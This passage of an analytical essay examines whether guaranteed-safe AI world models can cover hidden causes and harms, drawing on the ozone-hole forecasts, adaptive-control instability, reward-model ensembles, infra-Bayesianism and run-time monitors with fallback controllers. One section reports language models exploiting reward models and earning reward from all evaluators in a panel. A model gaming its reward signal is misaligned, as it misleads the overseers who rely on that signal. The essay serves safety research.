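The gas fire and relief valve examples are invented, but atmospheric chemists and control engineers have met the same problem in models they had built carefully and compared with one another.

### Polar clouds and the ozone hole

By the 1980s, chemists could explain in some detail how chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy ozone. CFCs rise into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then destroy more ozone. But chlorine can also end up in hydrogen chloride or chlorine nitrate, which don't destroy ozone. A forecast of ozone loss therefore depends on how much of the chlorine is in an active form.

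For a 1985 international assessment, Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues asked modelling groups to run the same scenarios. *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes* compares six one-dimensional models, which represent only height, and three two-dimensional models, which also represent latitude. The groups worked at universities, government laboratories and the chemical company DuPont, and each modelled air movement in its own way. But they all used the same recommended rates for chemical reactions, and none of their models included reactions on particle surfaces.

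To account for uncertainty, the chemists in one study drew every reaction rate at random from within its laboratory error and ran a one-dimensional model 329 times. With CFC emissions at about their rate at the time, the average long-run loss of ozone was 6.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.5 percentage points. When they kept only the 125 runs that agreed with measurements of three gases at a height of 25 kilometres, the average loss fell to 3.0 per cent and the standard deviation to 2.2 points. Checking the runs against data made the forecast more precise and more reassuring, but in Seshia's terms the chemists had varied the parameters and some of the dynamics, not the variables.

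Meanwhile, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, reported that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen considerably. By 1984, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, the ozone layer above the Halley research station was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. Johnston and colleagues added a short note on the discovery to their chapter, which allows a direct comparison:

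| Forecast or measurement | Loss of total ozone |
|---|---|
| One-dimensional models, long-run loss at 1980 emissions | 5–9% |
| Two-dimensional models, long-run loss in polar regions | about 14% |
| One two-dimensional model, set against the Antarctic measurements | 2–3% |
| Measured in Antarctica, 1980–84 compared with 1957–73 | 5–30%, depending on the season |

At its worst, the measured loss was about ten times what that two-dimensional model gave and twice what such models predicted for polar regions in the long run. The note called it premature to do more than recommend that researchers study the article closely.

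What the models lacked was a set of reactions on the particles of polar stratospheric clouds, which form in extreme cold. Solomon (1999), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, reviews this chemistry. On the surface of a particle, the two harmless compounds react with each other:

HCl + ClONO₂ → HNO₃ + Cl₂

This reaction is very slow between gases, but on the clouds it converts harmless chlorine into Cl₂, which sunlight splits into chlorine atoms when the sun returns in spring. Each atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide. Two chlorine monoxide molecules then join, sunlight breaks up the pair, and the freed chlorine atoms repeat the process. Each round turns two ozone molecules into three ordinary oxygen molecules. A 1986 expedition to Antarctica led by Solomon found about a hundred times as much active chlorine as reactions between gases could explain. By the time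 of her review, about half of the ozone above Antarctica was disappearing each September.

The clouds were a hidden cause, and people noticed their effect because it changed the amount of ozone, which the models did include and British scientists had been measuring in Antarctica since the 1950s. The one-dimensional models also merged states, because a model that represents only height can't distinguish the air over Cairo from the much colder air at the same height over Antarctica. Farman and colleagues complained that people often accepted results for 30° north, Cairo's latitude, as estimates for the whole globe.

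Farman and colleagues first looked for an explanation among the variables chemists already used. They suggested that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to chlorine, mainly through the balance between two nitrogen oxides. They were right about the cold and the chlorine, but their proposal didn't include the clouds.

Johnston and colleagues knew about the reaction between hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate when they left it out, like the hydrologist who knows about arsenic but leaves it out of the model. They had listed it among the chemistry that the models omitted. They knew that it was fast on the walls of laboratory vessels, and thought it might also be fast on droplets of sulphuric acid in the stratosphere. But nobody had measured it under the right conditions, so they left it out and could not estimate how much uncertainty the omission added.

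The omission also continued after the discovery. *Theoretical Predictions*, a chapter of the 1989 assessment, acknowledges that surface reactions play an important role in polar regions, but its forecasts still exclude them because their rates were too uncertain. So a field can agree that a hidden cause is important and still publish a set of forecasts without it.

### A proof for every plant of one kind

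Control engineers call the system they want to control the *plant*. An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it runs, so it can control a plant whose properties aren't known exactly. In the late 1970s, several groups proved that their adaptive controllers would be stable for any values of the plant's unknown parameters. Such a proof resembles a worst-case check over an infinite set of models, one for each combination of values.

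Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) pointed out in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that all these proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's *relative degree*. This is the number of times one must differentiate the output before the input appears in the equation. They then simulated a plant that broke this assumption.

The controller's design assumed a plant with one state variable, the output *y*, which responds to the input *u* like this:

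dy/dt = −y + 2u

The controller sets the input to u = k_r·r + k_y·y, where *r* is the command, and adjusts the two gains k_r and k_y until the output follows the command in the desired way. Substituting this input into the equation gives

dy/dt = −(1 − 2k_y)·y + 2k_r·r.

For any fixed negative k_y, this system is stable. Making k_y more negative only makes it respond faster.

The simulated plant also contained a second component, such as a motor might add, which passes slow signals on almost unchanged but lags behind fast ones. In engineers' notation, the assumed plant is 2/(s + 1), and the real one is

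2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

For slow signals *s* is close to zero, so the second factor is close to 1, and a slow test would hardly reveal it. The extra component settles about fifteen times as fast as the rest of the plant. But it raises the relative degree from one to three, and a standard stability test shows that the real system becomes unstable once a fixed k_y falls below about −17, whereas no member of the assumed family has such a limit.

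Rohrs and colleagues ran the controller with various commands and disturbances, where the disturbance is an unwanted signal added to the output.

| Command | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | k_y drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 | k_y drifts, then unstable |

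The last two rows would worry an operator most, because the output settled and the error looked steady while k_y kept drifting until the system failed. The controller changes k_y at a rate proportional to the measured output times the tracking error. The disturbance appears in both the output and the error, and an oscillation multiplied by itself has a positive average, so it keeps pushing k_y in the same direction. Halving the disturbance makes the drift take four times as long but doesn't stop it.

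The stability proofs left out both the disturbance and the extra component, so the drift does not show the effect of the extra component alone. But in the assumed plant, a very negative k_y would not by itself have made the system unstable, and the first row had no disturbance.

In a commentary printed after the paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström offered a different explanation. A constant command gives the controller enough information to determine only one gain, but this controller adjusts two. Many pairs of gains then fit equally well, and a disturbance can push the controller from one pair to the next. He recommended varying the command slowly and strongly enough to determine both gains, or switching off the adaptation when the data are poor. He put more of the blame on the data, but agreed that the extra component makes large gains dangerous.

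Neither side proposed completing the model as the solution. Rohrs and colleagues thought trying to model everything a plant does at high frequencies was futile, and suggested safety nets such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues later gave a solution for linear plants whose states can be measured, which keeps the adjusted parameters within a boundary. In the example above, a limit of −5 on k_y would stop the slow drift well short of −17. It might not prevent the failure in the first row, where the system went unstable while its gains were still in a range that is stable according to an ordinary linear analysis.

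### Models that learn from the same material

Nobody writes out a list of variables for a neural network, so it is harder to tell whether several networks have missed the same one. The closest experiments tested groups of reward models, which, as described earlier, reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. In the same 2023 work, Eisenstein and colleagues examined several specific ways language models had exploited the reward models and found that groups did not prevent them. Coste and colleagues had judged groups effective that year, but their experiments used synthetic preference labels instead of human ones.

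Eisenstein and colleagues also criticised a method that closely resembles worst-case planning, in which researchers train a language model against the lowest reward within a calculated range of uncertainty. The range covers errors that arise because the reward model has seen only a limited number of human comparisons between answers. It does not cover errors caused by what the underlying network failed to represent after *pretraining*, the initial training on a large body of text. If the pretrained network cannot distinguish a sound citation from an invented one, collecting more comparisons will narrow the range, but the network will still be unable to tell them apart.

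Designers tend to share more between models to save compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews later methods, including one that attaches several small output layers to a single shared network. If the shared network discards a feature, none of the output layers can use it. According to the review, researchers found that also giving each member its own small adjustments to the network's weights worked better against exploitation.

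Using a group of models can also make the problem harder to see. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, the reward from several AI evaluators rose more smoothly than the reward from one, which an engineer might reasonably have found encouraging. But the late fall in accuracy described earlier still happened, apparently because the language model had learned to answer in ways that earned reward from all the evaluators.

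*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) studied shared errors more directly. For multiple-choice questions, it measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. With four options and random wrong answers, two models would match a third of the time. The paper found that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so for accurate models and for models that share a developer or a base architecture. Choosing the most accurate models for a panel therefore also tends to select those whose remaining errors are most alike.

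Correlated errors do not by themselves show that models share an ontology. Suppose two language models both answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Both may have learned the wrong answer, perhaps from the same web pages, even though they can represent Canberra and the concept of a capital. A third model that answers "Canberra" would add the right answer to the set, which would be impossible if no model could represent it. Similar training methods or the questions themselves could also produce matching errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that its measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the right one and more accurate models may tend to choose those.

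Studies of *converging representations* are more relevant because they compare models' internal states instead of their answers. But *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, the 2026 paper discussed earlier, found the extent of convergence unclear. Convergence also isn't bad in itself, since the networks may have found the same good summary. To find a common blind spot, researchers would have to compare what the networks have discarded, which is much harder to look for.

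Separately trained networks could plausibly learn to discard the same information. As noted earlier, a state that suffices for the task may not suffice for safety. The clearest example of a model built around its task in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey from October 2026, is MuZero, which plans by searching through possible moves. It learns an internal state that predicts rewards, the value of a position and promising moves, but it doesn't learn to reconstruct its observations. The survey notes that rewards, tasks and search targets largely determine what such models preserve. Ten of them could start from different random weights and still all drop a warning light that had never affected the reward.

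The survey also proposes a test that compares two versions of a model and records a *decision-critical error* if any safety-relevant relation differs between them, such as which plans are feasible or which plan ranks as safest. The test sensibly ignores harmless differences between predictions. But if neither version represents the warning light, the two may agree on every relation, and the test will record no error.

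The survey also recommends a more informative method: probing a model's internal state for the hazard. If a probe can recover the warning light from that state, the model kept the information and the fault lies later in the system. If it can't, the information may have been lost. Researchers could run the same probe on every model in a set, but they would have to think of the warning light first. If the probe failed on every model, that would be much better evidence of a common omission than matching wrong answers. The survey covers 163 works and reports that few studies follow the whole chain from a model's prediction to its consequence, so the evidence for shared blind spots in learned world models is still mostly indirect.

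### Stanford's unconceived alternatives

Kyle Stanford's argument, mentioned earlier with the catch-all hypothesis, implies that scientists in general are in this position. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), he observes that scientists often accept a theory after eliminating every rival they can think of, which is reliable only if the truth is among the candidates. He argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that the evidence of their time supported about as well, and that later scientists accepted. He concludes that today's scientists are probably missing some too, at least in fundamental theory.

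One of his main examples is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. In 1868, Darwin proposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring, so the parent's body shapes the child's. According to Stanford, Darwin did not consider that both bodies might develop from the same inherited material, which would be a common cause of their resemblance. Darwin's theory included the parent, the child and their resemblance, but it divided the causes wrongly, as the driver with the failing alternator did.

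Critics have questioned the inference from past scientists' failures of imagination to those of present scientists. Michael Devitt (2011) replies that scientific methods have improved, so failures in the nineteenth century are poor evidence about the present. Ludwig Fahrbach (2011) adds that most scientific work has been done since the mid-twentieth century, and that the best theories have been fairly stable over that period. Anjan Chakravartty (2008) objects instead that an alternative nobody has thought of may preserve the parts of current theories that we have most reason to believe. In response to the argument from progress, Stanford suggests that peer review, competition for grants and large projects make modern scientists less likely to explore unusual theories.

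Devitt's reply seems strong for theories that have faced many different tests, but the ozone models show how easily experts can overestimate their progress. Between 1975 and 1981, one group's forecast of the long-run ozone loss from CFCs went from 14 per cent to 7, then to 19, then to 5. Johnston and colleagues attribute such changes largely to better measurements of reaction rates and to reactions that chemists had overlooked. In 1985, the same year Farman and colleagues published their measurements, Johnston and colleagues wrote that one might reasonably hope critical steps were now less likely to be missing.

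Chakravartty's objection is less useful to a planner than to a scientific realist. Most of what the models contained about chlorine and ozone was correct and still held after the discovery of the surface reactions, but their forecasts for Antarctica were badly wrong.

These cases don't show how often sets of models miss something important. Stanford chose episodes in which somebody eventually found the missing alternative. The ozone models are famous because they failed, and Rohrs and colleagues designed their simulations to expose a weakness. A fair estimate would need a sample of model sets chosen before anyone knew how they had performed, including the many that left out nothing important, which few people write about. Even then, it would miss any omissions that nobody has yet discovered. The ozone models would count as both a failure and a success. According to Solomon, reactions between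 gases have depleted about 10 per cent of the ozone near 40 kilometres, as chemists had predicted without including surface reactions.

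## How much do guaranteed-safe designs cover by leaving things open?

Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI answer complaints about missing detail by saying that a world model has to be sound but doesn't have to be complete. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defines a model as sound if everything it implies is true, and complete if it implies everything that is true. For example, a forecast that a machine will stay below 50°C can be sound without giving the exact temperature.

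This reply covers more than it first seems to, because a quantity that a model leaves open can absorb the effects of a cause that the model omits. But a model of temperatures implies nothing about carbon monoxide, and so nothing false about it. The model can therefore be perfectly sound and still allow the vents to be closed.

### What a sound abstraction is

A sound over-approximation allows at least every behaviour the real system can show, described in the model's own variables. Dalrymple and colleagues give the exact condition in a footnote. Let f be the real dynamics, which take each real state in X to a probability distribution over the next one. Let a relate each real state to one or more abstract states in A, and let g be the model's dynamics, which take each abstract state to a distribution over A. The model is a sound abstraction if

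f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g,

where each side reads from left to right. On the left, the world takes a step and someone then describes the result in the model's terms. On the right, someone describes the starting state and the model then takes a step. The sign ⪯ means that the right-hand side must allow whatever the left-hand side can produce.

Suppose a model records a room's temperature to the nearest degree, and the room loses between 0.6 and 1.1 degrees an hour with the heating off. A room recorded as 19 may be anywhere from 18.5 to 19.5°C, so after an hour it is between 17.4 and 18.9°C, which the model records as 17, 18 or 19. A sound model must therefore allow all three to follow 19, while a model in which 18 always follows 19 would be more definite but sometimes wrong.

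The real states recorded as 19 also include rooms with an open window, which might cool to 12°C in an hour. If windows can open, a sound model must allow 12 as well, though it doesn't need a variable for windows. But to prove that a model is sound, someone has to describe the real room, and if they forget windows, they will "prove" that 17, 18 and 19 are enough.

### Leaving people's behaviour open

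Nondeterminism means leaving a quantity open within stated limits, without giving probabilities, so that the check must hold for every value within those limits. Dalrymple and colleagues propose it for people and other systems too complex to model both accurately and legibly. The model lists possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must show that the plan is safe whichever of these people choose.

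The water company could use this method to account for households that fill their baths when it announces a possible shortage. It might let demand take any value from 90 to 140 million litres a day, and approve a plan only if the supply would last at 140. It would not need a theory of why people fill their baths.

Checking every combination of behaviours quickly becomes impossible. If each of thirty households either fills the bath or doesn't, there are more than a billion combinations. The verifier can avoid most of this work by checking only the highest total demand, but only if nothing else about the households matters. Households that store drinking water in old chemical drums may poison themselves without using more water than the model allows.

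### When an open quantity covers a hidden cause

As the earlier derivation showed, a worst-case check can bound the real risk of a forbidden outcome only if some model gives that outcome at least its real probability. Designers can secure this with a condition on each step. **For every history and action, the true distribution of the next represented state must lie in the set that the model allows.** In symbols,

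P(s′ | h, u) ∈ K(h, u) for every h and u,

where h is the history of represented states and actions so far, u is the next action, s′ is the next represented state, and K(h, u) is the allowed set. An omitted variable can influence s′ in any way at all, provided the resulting distribution stays inside K.

We can see why this is enough by working backwards from the end of the plan. At the last step, the true distribution is one of those the model allows, so the true probability of a forbidden outcome can't exceed the highest probability the model allows. One step earlier, the true probability is an average of such last-step probabilities, weighted by another allowed distribution, so it can't exceed the model's highest value there either. Repeating the argument back to the start gives a bound for the whole plan.

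The factory's original models broke this condition because they capped each relief valve's probability of failure at 2 per cent, regardless of whether the other had failed. In reality, the first valve fails only on very cold days, when the second fails with probability 50 per cent. If the designers kept the 2 per cent limit for the first valve but allowed up to 50 per cent for the second once the first had failed, the worst-case probability of both failing would be 0.02 × 0.5 = 1 per cent. That covers the true figure of 0.5 per cent without any variable for the weather.

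| What the designers allow | Highest probability of both valves failing in a day |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% for each valve, independently | 0.04% |
| Up to 2% for the first, then up to 20% for the second | 0.4% |
| Up to 2% for the first, then up to 50% for the second | 1% |
| Up to 2% for the first, then anything for the second | 2% |
| **True probability** | **0.5%** |

The bound of 1 per cent is 25 times looser than the original 0.04 per cent. If the factory can tolerate a joint failure on 0.7 per cent of days, the tank is acceptable, but the designers will reject it because the bound exceeds that limit. Someone still has to choose the 50 per cent figure, and a designer who thought 20 per cent was generous would calculate a worst case below the true rate.

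Data on how often the valves fail together would help set a bound. In the earlier test of both valves over 1,000 days, the first valve failed on ten days, and the second also failed on five of them. At 95 per cent confidence, the second valve's true failure rate when the first has failed could be as high as about 78 per cent. A careful designer might assume that rate, which gives a bound of about 1.6 per cent. The designer could also leave the second valve's behaviour completely open and accept a bound of 2 per cent. This needs no joint data, but the bound is no lower than it would be with only the first valve.

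The limits must hold "for every history", not only on average. Suppose very cold days come in spells, so that each is followed by another with probability 60 per cent. The day after a failure, the first valve fails with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 per cent, far above its limit of 2 per cent, and both fail with probability 15 per cent. The long-run rates are the same as before, so an engineer who looked only at averages would wrongly think the model covered this case. In the formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues, the allowed set depends only on the current state and action, so to allow for cold spells the designers would have to record yesterday's failures as part of today's state.

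### Why hidden harms remain

The coverage condition limits the probability of outcomes that the specification forbids. In the old house, the specification forbids temperatures below 18°C or above 23°C. A designer could leave the insulation, the weather and the residents' habits open and satisfy the condition for every history, and the guarantee would be true but would still concern only the temperature.

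Widening the limits doesn't help. If the model allows almost any temperature, the controller rejects both the closed vents and the open ones. The designer could instead add a variable for "some other harm" and leave it open, but then every plan would fail in the worst case, as with the catch-all hypothesis. To approve any plan, the designer would need a reason to limit this harm for some plans and not for others, and the obvious reason here is that gas fires need air.

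Leaving probabilities open can cover merged states, but it can also make a system needlessly cautious. The warehouse robot's models had no variable for acid, but they did have one for spills. If the designers allow any probability of a spill up to 50 per cent when the robot handles boxes fast, the models cover the lorry full of acid. The robot will then handle every box slowly, including the books, because its models still don't distinguish books from acid.

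### Hypotheses about part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and others, allows a hypothesis to leave some things open. In the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she discusses an agent that watches a sequence of bits and has hypotheses only about the even-numbered ones. An ordinary Bayesian agent must also give the odd bits a distribution, perhaps that of a fair coin, which may be wrong. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can constrain the even bits and allow any distribution for the odd ones.

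*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows the benefit with a bet. Omega, who is very good at predicting people, has two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50 per cent chance that the answer is yes. Omega will ask one of them, and the player wins $1.10 for a correct answer or loses $1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks these are good odds. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, Omega can pick one that he gets wrong, so Bob loses an average of 47.5 cents a round.

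Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, leaves open how Omega chooses the question. Her hypothesis is a set containing every possible rule for choosing, and she would lose money betting under the worst of them, so she refuses to bet. Bob makes the same kind of mistake as the valve designers. He has the right probability for each question but is wrong about how the choice of question depends on the answers. Ingrid avoids this mistake without knowing how Omega makes predictions.

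*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives a more practical example, in which an algorithm sets the traffic lights in a small town. Two roads lead from a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The average number of trips to the beach and cinema together is constant, but the split between them depends on the weather, the films showing and perhaps the lights. A hypothesis therefore fixes the average total and leaves the split open.

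Suppose 600 drivers leave the residential area and 500 use the third road. Kosoy's formula for waiting time gives these results for two settings of the lights, each with a 60-second cycle:

| Setting | Everyone goes to the beach | Everyone goes to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| Equal green times for all roads | 200 minutes | 200 minutes |
| 40 seconds of green for the beach road, 20 for the cinema road | 172 minutes | 272 minutes |

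The worst-case rule prefers equal times, because their result doesn't depend on the part that the hypothesis leaves open.

Whether this method helps with a missing variable depends on what the hypotheses and losses describe. In the traffic example, an outcome is the number of trips on each of three roads. The hypotheses constrain those numbers, and the loss depends only on them and the light settings. Kosoy first describes the goal as a mixture of travel time and accidents, but the worked example, which she calls extremely simplistic, leaves accidents out. A setting that reduced waiting but caused more accidents would therefore score well under every hypothesis, however much each one left open.

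The general theory has the same structure. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) fixes a set of possible outcomes D, which the learner knows from the start. In each round, the learner chooses an action, and an adversary chooses any distribution over D that the true hypothesis allows. The learner then sees the outcome and receives a reward that is a known function of the action and the outcome.

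*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes beliefs that are slightly richer than sets of distributions, because each distribution also has an offset. An offset is a number, so it can change how an outcome scores but can't add a new outcome.

Kosoy and Pathak measure success by *regret*, how far the learner's total reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis. They give an efficient algorithm for a special case where rewards are linear and each hypothesis consists of linear equations for the average outcome. The algorithm's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples. They also show that several small generalisations make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases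 probably doesn't exist.

These results assume that one of the partial hypotheses is true. This is a much weaker assumption than having a complete true model, since "the total is constant" can be true even when every detailed theory of beachgoers is false. A hypothesis that leaves everything open would satisfy the assumption trivially, but it would give the planner no information to plan with.

A designer could also add more outcomes to D. If the water company included hospital admissions, a hypothesis could constrain the predicted admissions under the river plan and leave them open under the well plan, without mentioning arsenic. The harm would then be represented and only its cause hidden, which partial hypotheses can handle. But someone has to think of recording admissions. Regret is also the wrong measure for irreversible harm. A bound on regret limits only the total loss over many rounds,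 so a learner with very low regret could still close the vents once to see what happened.

### From physics to no model at all

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would give if they worked.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
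| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world |

Levels 4 and 5 are the most relevant here because they seem to leave the least room for forgetting something.

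At Level 4, the designer would have to derive the independence of two valves from the physics of metal, grease and ice, rather than declare it. If the designer had never thought about cold weather, the proof would fail, because the equations apply on cold days too. This would defend against hidden causes without relying on anyone's imagination, provided the designer hasn't assumed mild weather in the starting conditions. The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building such models in layers, much as scientists describe a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms.

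Level 4 protects much less against hidden harms. Carbon monoxide is part of physics, but a sound abstraction may leave it out. At the extreme, a model could have a single state, "the world is some way or other", to which every real situation maps. A very short proof would show that this model is a sound abstraction of physics, but the model would be useless. Soundness limits what a model can imply about the variables it keeps, but the designer still chooses which variables to keep.

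Under the paper's definition of guaranteed-safe AI, what a model can leave out depends on the specification, so a model built to check for shortages can leave out arsenic. But the definition requires designers to account for the cold, because it affects whether both valves fail, and to over-approximate such effects conservatively if feasible.

Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine which molecules are toxic. Dalrymple and colleagues want designers to infer the missing facts about human cells from data and to treat the remaining uncertainty conservatively. But designers must first decide whose cells to study and which effects to count as toxic. A substance that harms only unborn children could pass a specification written for adults, even if the model described every molecule correctly.

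Level 5 uses no world model, so there is no forecast that a hidden cause could make wrong. But this also means a verifier can check only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, not what happens afterwards. One of the paper's examples is a machine that nobody can log into without the correct credentials. The proof holds regardless of the weather or the economy, but it offers no protection if an employee sells a password.

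Even this kind of proof makes assumptions about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. The proofs covered only the software, so the state of the chip was a hidden cause. They propose hardware with its own physics-based proofs, including sensors that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them. This extends the guarantee to the chip, but the guarantee then depends again on a model, this time of the chip.

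Designers can mix levels within one system. The paper suggests modelling a system's sensors at Level 5 and using weaker models for its interactions with society. That is sensible, but any guarantee about effects on people then depends on the weaker models, where designers are also most likely to leave something out.

### Dickson's objections and the published reply

Much of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers objections by Andrew Dickson, who doubts that formal verification can give strong guarantees about the physical world. He argues that any proof would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He also thinks a proof would need detailed data about the starting conditions.

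Dickson's example is the Perseverance lander, which carried a rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but not that the lander would land safely or that a short circuit would not stop the computer.

The response agrees that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that a sound over-approximation is enough. Designers don't need to measure the starting conditions exactly if they leave them open within limits. The response also says Dickson presents a false choice between complete certainty and mere estimates, because one can prove an upper bound on a probability, such as at most a 1 per cent chance that some component exceeds 15°C.

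The response is right about the starting conditions, and the coverage condition shows why. A model could even cover the short circuit by letting the lander's computer fail at any moment with some small probability. This would also cover radiation and loose screws, without naming any of these causes. But Dickson could reasonably ask where that probability comes from. If it is too low, the guarantee is false, and if the designers leave it completely open, no landing plan passes.

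One of the response's own examples shows how hard it is to establish soundness. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation, where the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest thing to model. The engineers represented it with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. The response acknowledges that this abstraction has no certified error bound, and suggests that a run-time monitor could switch to a backup controller when the data stop matching the model. The robot is good evidence that a crude model can be useful, but not that engineers can prove such a model sound.

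Most of this exchange is about how accurately a model can represent quantities that both sides would include. The response describes a model that can be "agnostic about the value of some other variable", which assumes the model has that variable. This understates what the method can do about hidden causes, because the valve designers could cover the cold without a variable for it. But the response doesn't solve the problem of hidden harms, because a model with no variable for a harm has no value to be agnostic about.

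### A common language and a common list

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme would have been the most direct test of these ideas in the physical world, but it has since moved towards software. In a November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he had stopped a competition that would have funded a team to train specialised AI systems for the programme. Instead, he wanted to extend its modelling and proof tools beyond the control of physical systems to software, hardware and less formal kinds of knowledge. As a demonstration, he favoured a formally verified firewall, which could protect internet connections between power stations or water systems.

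ARIA later also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though the first-round projects continue to their scheduled end. According to ARIA's programme page, the programme has £59 million, Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple is now technical adviser. A call for proposals, open until 1 July 2026, sought teams to build and verify security-critical components and teams to attack them.

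In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann gives a second reason for the change of course, which is that international agreement to put powerful AI behind a verified "gatekeeper" has become less likely. The programme therefore now concentrates on making society more resilient. It is due to end in late 2027. Energy, transport and medical devices are still listed as later applications.

Omissions are easier to control in software, as the separation logic example showed. There is also a good precedent from an earlier American programme, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by experts on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But we would learn little from success with a firewall about whether designers can list what matters in a hospital.

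The programme's theoretical goal is still the *meta-ontology* from Dalrymple's original thesis. Ammann wants it to allow infinite and continuous sets of states, and to let people combine different modelling languages, such as Markov processes and circuit diagrams, though the term "meta-ontology" could suggest that ARIA wants everyone to share one ontology. She compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the basis for the database language SQL.

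Two water companies can both use SQL while only one has a column for arsenic, because SQL doesn't determine which columns a database has. A common modelling language likewise leaves each team free to choose its own variables, and makes it easier to combine the teams' models or compare what they contain. Reiter's remark that a language determines an ontology applies more to the vocabulary a team writes in such a language than to the language itself.

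Models could still come to share a list of variables through reuse. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists as an advantage that developers can spread the cost of a world model and specification by using them for many AI systems. If a well-audited model of a water network becomes standard, other companies will sensibly start from it and adjust the rainfall, the pumps and the number of customers. Each company will then have its own model, but none of these models will include arsenic unless the original did or someone adds it.

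## Can the models notice the gap and add what is missing?

A designer who can't list every relevant variable in advance may be able to find the missing ones later, from data that arrive while the system runs, if leaving them out makes the models' predictions fail to match the data.

### Which omissions leave a trace

A hidden cause can show up as a failed prediction. If heavy pumping cracks the water company's mains, less water reaches the town than the models forecast. A hidden cause can also show up as an unexplained correlation, like the two relief valves that keep failing on the same days. When models merge different states into one, the same action can lead to different outcomes. For example, the warehouse robot handles two boxes of the same size and weight in the same way, and only one of them leaks.

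A hidden harm may leave no trace in the readings. In the old house with the gas fire, the thermometer and the gas meter match the forecasts whether or not the air is poisoned, so any alarm that depends only on those readings will go off equally often in either case.

Real harms are seldom so well hidden. A fire short of oxygen burns less efficiently, so a precise enough meter might record slightly more gas for the same warmth. But an engineer who noticed this would probably blame a draught. A clearer sign might come later, when the residents lost consciousness and stopped adjusting the thermostat.

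### Monitoring with something to fall back on

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a run-time monitor for the table-tennis robot. Such a monitor compares incoming data with the models' predictions and switches to a backup controller if they differ too much. Designers can also approve a plan for only a limited period, after which the system shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves the plan again.

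The monitor has to separate real deviations from noise. Suppose it checks the temperature once an hour and raises an alarm whenever the reading falls outside the range where the model expects 99 per cent of readings. Even if the model is perfect, the monitor will raise a false alarm about every four days. Widening the range to cover 99.99 per cent of expected readings reduces false alarms to about one every 14 months, but the monitor then misses smaller deviations.

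A monitor also has to give warning before the harm occurs. In the designers' worst model, both relief valves fail together on one day in 2,500. Two joint failures within 400 days would then have a probability of only about 1 per cent, so a cautious engineer might reject the model after the second. The true rate is one day in 200, so the second joint failure comes after 400 days on average. The monitor would therefore have detected the hidden cause only after the tank had twice been without protection.

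A design called *black-box simplex* deals with timing by pairing an advanced controller with a simple, conservative one. The verifier only has to prove that the conservative controller could still bring the system back to safety over at least the next two time steps, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. This makes the proof much shorter, but the models still determine which states count as recoverable. The heating models, for example, would class a room at 19°C as recoverable regardless of what was in the air.

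The choice of fallback matters for the same reason. If the conservative controller keeps the last settings, the vents stay closed. If it turns off the fire and opens the vents, it protects the residents even if its designers didn't know why this works. They may have copied what a careful owner does when leaving the house.

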